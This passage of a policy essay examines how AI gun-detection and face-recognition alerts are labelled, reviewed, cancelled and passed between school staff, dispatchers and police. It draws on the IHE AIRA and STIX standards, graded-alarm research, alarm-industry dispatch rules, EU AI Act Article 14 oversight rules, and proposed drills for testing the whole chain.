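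*AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) is a closer model for alerts. It is a trial standard for scans, published by IHE, a group that works out how hospital systems should exchange data. A reviewer can accept, modify or reject each AI finding or mark it "unable to assess", and can add findings that the AI missed. If the software marks three suspicious spots on a lung scan and the radiologist rejects one, the system creates a new result with the other two. It hides the original from ordinary clinical view and separately stores the verdicts on all three.

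Hiding the rejected finding keeps a ward doctor from acting on it by mistake. The Iraqi defector's report should have been hidden in the same way. Staff who check quality can still retrieve a rejected finding and count how often the AI was wrong. IHE notes that these statistics require reviewers to document every incorrect result, including findings the AI missed. A record of only the clinically useful findings would make the software look better than it is.

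The standard is weaker on disagreements. When a second reviewer repeats an assessment, the second name replaces the first, and IHE doesn't specify what to do if two reviewers working at the same time reach different verdicts. So a doctor could see one confident answer after two experts had disagreed, as agencies reading the FBI's fingerprint reports did.

### Confidence, revocation and dissent in STIX

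Security teams use STIX to warn each other about, for example, an internet address that hackers seem to be using. The sender can attach a confidence value from 0 to 100. A separate *opinion* lets another organisation disagree. In simplified form:

```
type:         indicator
id:           A
confidence:   70
revoked:      false

type:         opinion
about:        A
opinion:      strongly-disagree
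explanation:  this is our own backup server
```

In STIX, OASIS defines the confidence value as how sure the sender is that the information is correct, and treats a missing value as "unspecified", not as zero. Its conversion tables turn the number into words on several scales, including the terms of Directive 203, which US intelligence analysts use. The ranges differ from the directive's, so a 57% judgement is "likely" under the directive but "roughly even chance" in STIX. An unreviewed gun alert at 8% changes from "very unlikely" to "almost no chance". A dismissed alert's 0.5% chance of being true can't be recorded because the value has to be a whole number, and 0 means "impossible" on one of the scales.

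Converting a value to words and back can distort it much more. On the scale of low, medium and high, everything from 30 to 69 is "medium", which becomes 50 when software converts it back. Everything from 70 to 100 is "high", which becomes 85. Warnings with values of 69 and 70 would therefore come back as 50 and 85. The second warning would change from "likely" to "very likely" without any new evidence. Software should keep the original number and use the words only for display.

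The revoked marker shows that the sender no longer considers the item valid. Only the sender can set it, and the change is permanent. OASIS doesn't specify what recipients should do with revoked information, so one company may unblock a revoked address while another keeps blocking it.

Revocation can also miss edited copies. If a second company changes the warning and republishes it, the new version gets a new ID and the second company counts as its sender. The standard recommends a link back to the original but doesn't require one. When the first company revokes its warning, the edited version stays valid until somebody notices. Something similar happened in 2002, when US intelligence issued its fabrication notice without attaching it to the report.

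The backup server's owner can't revoke someone else's warning, but can object to it in an opinion or a free-text note. Opinions use a fixed scale, so software can count them, but a program can follow the standard without reading them. The undated notes *STIX2.0 to STIX2.1 changes* list opinions among the items that MISP, a platform for sharing information about threats, could not yet handle. MISP users would have received the warning but not an objection sent as an opinion. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* includes separate tests for sharing confidence values and opinions, so a buyer can at least ask which of these a product has passed.

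### Do people use graded alarms?

Recording a probability helps only if people use it. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from research on *graded alarms*, which have several levels rather than just on and off.

In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display indicated a signal. An automated monitor used colour or synthetic speech to convey how likely a signal was. The monitor could improve performance on both tasks. The researchers concluded that alarms graded by likelihood can help people divide their attention without necessarily requiring more of it.

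Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with ordinary ones. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, followed its alarms more often and did better on both the alarm task and a second task. They did best when they could also check the underlying data.

Extra alert levels don't always help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a tracking task and alerts about nearby aircraft. Alerts with three levels were no better than alerts with two.

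The results may be mixed because levels differ in how much information they add. In the opening example, splitting the gun alerts at a score of 0.9 produced one group that was 40% true and another that was about 1% true, which is a good reason to treat them differently. Splitting them into groups that were 9% and 7% true would only add another word to read. Levels can also do harm if people learn to ignore the lower one, since one of the nine detected guns was in the lower group.

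The people in these experiments saw the alarm themselves and then responded to it. The results therefore support showing a grade to a reviewer more strongly than expecting the grade to reach a dispatcher by phone.

Research on AI has similarly found that people can use a model's confidence level without making better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. People who could see the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks to correct its mistakes.

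A police officer who reads "8%" has the same difficulty. The low number is a reason to doubt the alert, but the officer needs a second camera or a person near the student to find out whether it is correct. An alert with a low probability should therefore come with a way to check it.

### The Kenwood alert, rewritten

The messages below apply the field list to the alert of October 20, 2025. Their wording and the alert number are invented, but the times, the reviewers and the rate come from the published accounts.

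| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | "NOT REVIEWED. Omnilert alert 417: object resembling a gun, outside Kenwood High. Fewer than 1 in 100 alerts here have needed police. District safety staff are checking. For your information only. Verdict due by 7:07: [link]" |
| 7:06 p.m. | "CANCELLED. Omnilert alert 417, Kenwood High. Two safety officials and a police facilitator have reviewed the image and dismissed the alert. Do not report it. If you already have, call the safety office now: [number]" |

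The reviewers should add what they think the object is, if they know.

The link would open a page with the current status stamped across every frame of the video. The principal at Kenwood could have missed the cancellation while zooming in on the image, but a stamp across the whole picture would stay visible at any zoom. The page would also have to refresh itself, so that someone who opened it at 7:05 and looked again at 7:17 would see the new status. A screenshot that person then sent to the school's police officer would include the word "CANCELLED".

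The alert number lets people who receive the alert secondhand look up its status. A dispatcher who hears "Omnilert alert 417" can do this in seconds, but only if every caller passes the number on.

The rate of 1 in 100 is the most debatable part of the first message. It might stop a principal from panicking, but it might also lead one to ignore a real gun. A district should test the message with and without the rate before using either version.

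### Objections

Fuller alerts take longer to read, and the most common complaint about them is that busy people won't read them. The first message above has 35 words before the link. A Veterans Affairs clinician who gets 63 alerts a day, the median in the survey described earlier, would need about nine minutes to read 63 messages of that length. Most of that time comes from the number of alerts, and the clinician would have to open the record anyway if the message left out the status. HL7 limits the reading by attaching only a short label and keeping the details in a separate record. The same division works for gun alerts if the short part contains the verdict.

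A better objection is that a percentage can seem more precise than the data justify, especially in a new system. In the invented district, 171 of 271 confirmed alerts (63%) were true, which is consistent with an underlying rate of about 57% to 69%. A district where 6 of 10 confirmed alerts were true could report a similar figure, 60%, but its data are consistent with anything from about 31% to 83%. Writing "6 of 10" instead of "60%" lets readers see that the sample is small without any statistics.

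A live record can be out of date too. A reviewer may dismiss an alert over the phone and forget to enter the verdict, or a new camera may make last year's success rate irrelevant. Readers may trust such a record more than an old text message because it looks current. The expiry time helps with forgotten verdicts if it changes the status to "unknown, call the safety office". It should never change the status to "dismissed", because nobody has established that the object is harmless.

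Reviewers may also fear that a written disagreement with an AI system will be used against them in court, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear has some basis. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient when an AI system had detected the problem than when the AI had missed it too.

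Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found a related pattern in how people judged doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged doctors who followed the advice more favourably than those who rejected it, but when it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge doctors more favourably for rejecting it.

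In both studies, people judged short written cases about doctors, without a trial or a discussion among jurors, so the effect on a school safety officer in a real court could be larger or smaller. The studies also don't show that reviewers would be better off writing nothing. The software usually keeps a record of the alert, so a lawyer may be able to prove that the system flagged a gun even if the reviewer wrote nothing. The reviewer would then have no record of why the dismissal seemed reasonable at the time.

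Bernstein and colleagues also found that people were less inclined to blame the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A reviewer who dismissed an alert about a real gun could probably defend that decision better if the record included "fewer than 1 in 100 alerts here have needed police" and a specific reason for the dismissal, rather than only "AI: gun. Reviewer: no."

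## Rules for acting on alerts and tests of the whole chain

Armed officers can be called even after a reviewer has recorded exactly why an object is a phone, because nobody has to open that record before calling them. At Kenwood High School, the system had listed the alert as cancelled for 11 minutes when the principal reported the alert. Clearer messages would have made the cancellation easier to notice, but rules can go further by making the next step, such as calling officers, depend on the alert's status.

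Gaube and colleagues argue that people can oversee an AI system only if they can recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do it. Otherwise they are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to prevent it. Baltimore County's safety staff were in roughly this position. They were responsible for the verdict but couldn't stop a call they didn't know about.

Much of the practical experience with such rules comes from burglar alarms, because police have long had to deal with false ones.

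### One office that calls the police

Under Baltimore County Public Schools' procedure, only the Department of School Safety brings in the police over an Omnilert alert. The delay is short if the office is staffed, and at Kenwood the review took about two minutes. The Baltimore Banner reports that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts have required police, so the review rarely delays a police response that is needed.

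The rule failed at Kenwood because it specified who should call but didn't prevent others from calling. The district has since told administrators with concerns to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. Both directors need to see the current verdict, or a principal may get an answer from someone who doesn't know the alert is closed.

Only the safety office should be allowed to report a camera alert to the police. Anyone may still report what they have seen in person, because it would be dangerous to stop a principal who sees a student with a gun from calling at once. The rule must also state that watching the alert's video doesn't count as seeing the gun in person, since a principal studying the clip may well feel like a witness.

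Some burglar alarms use a short delay instead. The *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024), from The Monitoring Association, a US trade group for alarm-monitoring companies, describes panels that wait a set time before transmitting an alarm and send nothing if the owner switches it off in that time. A school district could hold back the principals' copies of an alert until a reviewer has decided. The principal at Kenwood would then have received no live alert to report, but if there had been a real gun, the school would have lost two minutes' warning.

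### A status check before anyone acts

Sacramento makes the check part of the dispatcher's job. For one class of burglar alarm, the Sacramento Police Department's *Communications Directive 531.08* requires dispatchers to make sure that one of these things is true:

- the alarm company has tried twice to reach someone responsible for the building
- such a person is there or on the way
- such a person has asked for the police.

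The dispatcher must also have the company's correct callback number, so that someone can ask again later.

A check at this point covers everyone who might call, but only if the dispatcher knows that the report began with an alert. At Kenwood, the dispatcher might have learned this by asking the caller, "Did you see the gun yourself, or did someone send you an alert?"

The evidence that such checks work is limited. The Monitoring Association's standard builds on an older standard for confirming alarms, which is based on practices from studies supported by the alarm industry. Alarm companies benefit when police keep responding to their customers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

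Two phone calls may take a few minutes, and that delay matters more for a gun than for a burglary. But the check doesn't have to delay the police, because a dispatcher can send officers first, look up the alert's status while they drive, and radio the result before they leave the car. The lookup takes seconds, and the first officer reached Kenwood six minutes after the principal's report.

The standard also requires a monitoring centre to try to call off the police if it learns there is no emergency. This rule would not have helped at Kenwood, because the safety office cancelled the alert before someone else called the police. That is a good reason to log every cancellation in the dispatch system, as the students' lawyers propose, even when nobody has called the police yet.

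### A script with blanks

The standard includes a script for reporting a burglar alarm and a sample prompt card for operators. A school version could read, "This is about Omnilert alert ___. At ___ its status was ___." The caller has to open the record to complete the second sentence. The script takes about ten seconds to say, and the dispatcher can read the status back.

A frightened caller may forget the script, so the dispatcher's screen should show the same blanks to fill in. Hospital laboratories with scripts got read-backs slightly more often. This finding doesn't show whether officers approach a student differently after hearing "unconfirmed", but a drill could help to find out.

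### Responses that depend on the evidence

The Monitoring Association's standard sorts burglar alarms into five levels, which monitoring centres pass on to the police.

| Level | What the monitoring centre reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; it doesn't call the police |
| 1 | An alarm, with no other information |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably is |
| 3 | Someone is there and seems to threaten property |
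| 4 | Someone is there and seems to threaten life |

Level 1 is useful because police can see from it that nobody has confirmed anything. But the scale mixes the centre's certainty, which rises from level 1 to 2, with the severity of the possible crime, which rises from level 3 to 4. An unreviewed gun alert doesn't fit this scale well, because it concerns a threat to life but is only 8% likely to be real. A scale for gun alerts should rate certainty and severity separately.

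The City of Tucson's *Alarm Response* has call-takers decide whether an alarm is verified, which sets the call's level. An alarm counts as verified if there is video or sound of a possible crime, or if it triggers repeatedly and there have been two attempts to contact the customer, even if nobody has seen or heard anything. An officer who hears only "verified" can't tell which of these happened. Omnilert's use of the word had the same weakness.

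In the UK, the response also depends on the sender's record. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an inspectorate monitors each alarm company's false alarm rate. If a company is unwilling to reduce a high rate, police stop responding to its alarms unless there is evidence of a crime in progress. This gives companies a reason to check before they call, but it also means police may not respond to a real burglary because of the company's earlier false alarms.

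The Monitoring Association lists certified monitoring centres and reports that its standard is the subject of a resolution ratified by the International Association of Chiefs of Police. This is evidence that the standard has support and is in use, but not that it improves police response.

A lower priority usually means a longer wait, which may be acceptable for burglaries. For a possible gun, it is safer to vary how officers approach than how quickly they respond. When an alert is unreviewed, the thresholds worked out earlier support sending an officer to talk, but not drawing guns.

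### When no reviewer answers

Every rule that depends on a verdict needs a default for when there is none. In Sacramento, if two attempts to reach a responsible person fail, the dispatcher enters the alarm for dispatch under its own code. Police therefore respond even if no one answers, and the code still shows what kind of call it is.

A school district could give reviewers two minutes to answer an alert. After that, the dispatcher would send an officer with the words "nobody has reviewed this alert". Treating silence as a dismissal could let a real gunman through, and treating it as a confirmation would start an armed search over an alert with an 8% chance of being right. An unanswered alert waits for the full time limit, which the district can choose from its own records. If reviewers answer 97% of alerts within two minutes and 98% within three, waiting the third minute gets an answer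 for only one more alert in 100.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law includes a rule of this kind. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

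These duties concern the assigned overseer. They don't require anyone to pass on the overseer's verdict or doubts, so a patrol officer at the end of the chain could still receive only the words "possible match".

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a person's face out of a crowd. The organisation using the system may not take any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover a gun detector that recognises objects but doesn't identify people.

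Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person rule only if EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate there. The other duties in Article 14 still apply, but the exemption lets governments drop the second check in law enforcement, where a wrong match can put someone in jail.

The rule is also unclear about matches that one organisation passes to another, as West Fargo's police did with the Fargo police. It binds the organisation that uses the system, and sharing a match may or may not count as an action that requires two verifiers.

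The rules for this kind of system do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private stadium could therefore install face recognition in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without a second verifier.

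Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first standard, on quality management, came out that month and the rest were still in development. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises later guidance on how to meet the requirements themselves. Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "separately verified" means.

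### Two people, one cropped picture

Two people could comply with the rule while adding little protection. *Recital 73*, part of the law's preamble, says that both verifiers may work for the same organisation and that one may be the person operating the system. It also says that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. The recital warns against unnecessary burdens and delays but doesn't specify what the verifiers must look at.

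An example with invented figures shows why that matters. Out of 100 wrong face matches, 60 look wrong to a careful person who compares the two photos. The other 40 look right but conflict with something else in the file, such as proof that the suspect was in another state. Each reviewer independently catches 80% of the errors that can be detected from the material they have.

| Who checks | Wrong matches caught |
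|---|---|
| One person with only the photos | 48 |
| Two people with only the photos | 58 |
| One person with the whole file | 80 |
| Two people with the whole file | 96 |

One person with the whole file does better than any number of people with only the photos, who together can never catch more than 60. In the Fargo case, a hundred people could have compared Angela Lipps's face with the photo on the fake ID without discovering that the thief didn't have to look like the photo.

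The second person may also put in less effort. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites two aviation studies in which pairs detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone.

Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Participants searched images for rare targets, as radiologists do, either alone or in pairs, one after the other. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks. But pairs still found more targets than people working alone, whether or not the marks were visible. The second inspectors had more information than a person who receives only a name and a score, because they could see the whole image.

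Double-checks on hospital wards are a less favourable example. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks of medicines, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to sign for each medicine. The observers called these checks "performative at best", and one nurse explained that the dose had been right on Wednesday and was still right.

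An automatic log would record nearly all of these as two verifications. But when two people look at the same stripped-down alert, they both check the same information, and neither checks what the alert left out.

### How to test the whole chain

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways to assess compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, which might ask whether overseers have had adequate training and whether there is a stop button, or can test whether the oversight works. On the morning of October 20, 2025, Baltimore County had trained reviewers, a written procedure and a cancel button, so it might have passed a checklist.

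To run a real test, the organisers need to know the right answer in advance. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for checking AI's judgement in science. Someone establishes the correct answer independently, then inserts one known error and records whether it is detected. The procedure also compares a neutral request with an explicit request for an audit. For an alert system, that means running some drills without warning, because people who expect a test will read their messages more carefully.

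A drill for a school district could go like this:

1. Staff film a colleague holding a phone in an empty building and record what the object is.
2. They send the clip through the system as an ordinary alert.
3. A reviewer dismisses it, and the cancellation goes out at a known time.
4. Callers phone everyone who received the alert, including people who got a forwarded copy, and ask for its current status and the chance that it shows a gun.
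5. The organisers tell everyone that it was a test.

The phone call can distort the measurement, because asking about the alert may prompt someone to look it up. Callers should ask people to answer from memory, phone each person only once per drill, and call different people at different times.

Some test clips should show a replica gun, so that the organisers notice wrong dismissals immediately. Tests should also check that confirmed alerts get through, because a district that tested only cancellations could get a perfect score by teaching everyone to ignore alerts.

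### A small example with invented figures

In one drill, 12 people besides the reviewers receive an alert. Ten minutes after its dismissal, nine say that it has been dismissed, two think nobody has reviewed it and one can't be reached. The share who know is 9 of 12, or 75%, counting the person who can't be reached as not knowing because they may also act on the old alert. Half the recipients know within a minute, but the last one finds out after 26 minutes. The longest delay matters more than the typical one, since a single phone call from someone who hasn't heard can send the police.

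The organisers also run a tabletop version in which the alert passes from person to person, and each states the chance of a gun.

| Person | Stated chance | Rise in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer who dismissed the alert | 1% | – | – |
| Principal | 10% | 9 | 11 |
| School police officer | 25% | 15 | 3 |
| Dispatcher | 50% | 25 | 3 |
| Patrol officer | 60% | 10 | 1.5 |

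The odds of a gun grow about 150-fold over four handoffs, an average of 3.5-fold per handoff, although nobody has received new evidence of one. Odds show where information disappeared better than percentage points do. The odds grow most at the first handoff, where the principal missed most of the dismissal's weight as evidence, although the largest rise in percentage points comes at the handoff to the dispatcher. By the earlier thresholds, the principal's 10% would already justify sending an officer to talk, while the safety officer's 1% would justify only a quick check.

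One drill gives only a rough estimate. If 9 of 12 people know about a dismissal, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. If 90 of 120 know over ten drills, the range narrows to about 66% to 82%, though it narrows somewhat less if the same people take part each time. Rare failures are harder to rule out. Even after 20 drills without a needless call to the police, such a call could follow as many as one in seven cancellations.

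Airports already use part of this method. Cymek describes how X-ray machines insert fake images of threats into pictures of real bags, which makes targets less rare and helps screeners find real ones. But this only tests the screener, not whether a cancellation would reach a police officer two handoffs later. Published drills of a whole chain are hard to find. Baltimore County's annual scenario-based safety training would be a good place to try one.

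### Keeping a test from causing a real response

A drill that ends in an armed response would repeat the harm it is meant to prevent. Simpson reports that, according to the students' complaint, one officer at Kenwood thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

The district can give the dispatch centre the test's alert number and time in advance, so that a supervisor can stop any response. Marking every message "TEST" would be simpler, but recipients would then not behave as they normally do. A worried recipient might call in "a man with a weapon" without mentioning the alert, so the supervisor also needs the location, and an observer at the school should be in direct contact with the dispatch centre. Patrol officers should take part only in the tabletop version, in a classroom and without their weapons.

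A test script should never contain the words "This is not a drill", which appeared in Hawaii's script. The organisers also need an agreed phrase that ends the test immediately if a real emergency occurs.

People can miss the message "this was a test", just as they can miss any other cancellation. The organisers should phone everyone who hasn't acknowledged it, and keep the supervisor and the observer in place until everyone has answered. They should also permanently mark the alerts as tests in the record. Otherwise a staged clip could later count towards the district's share of true alerts, or turn up in a search for earlier incidents at the school.
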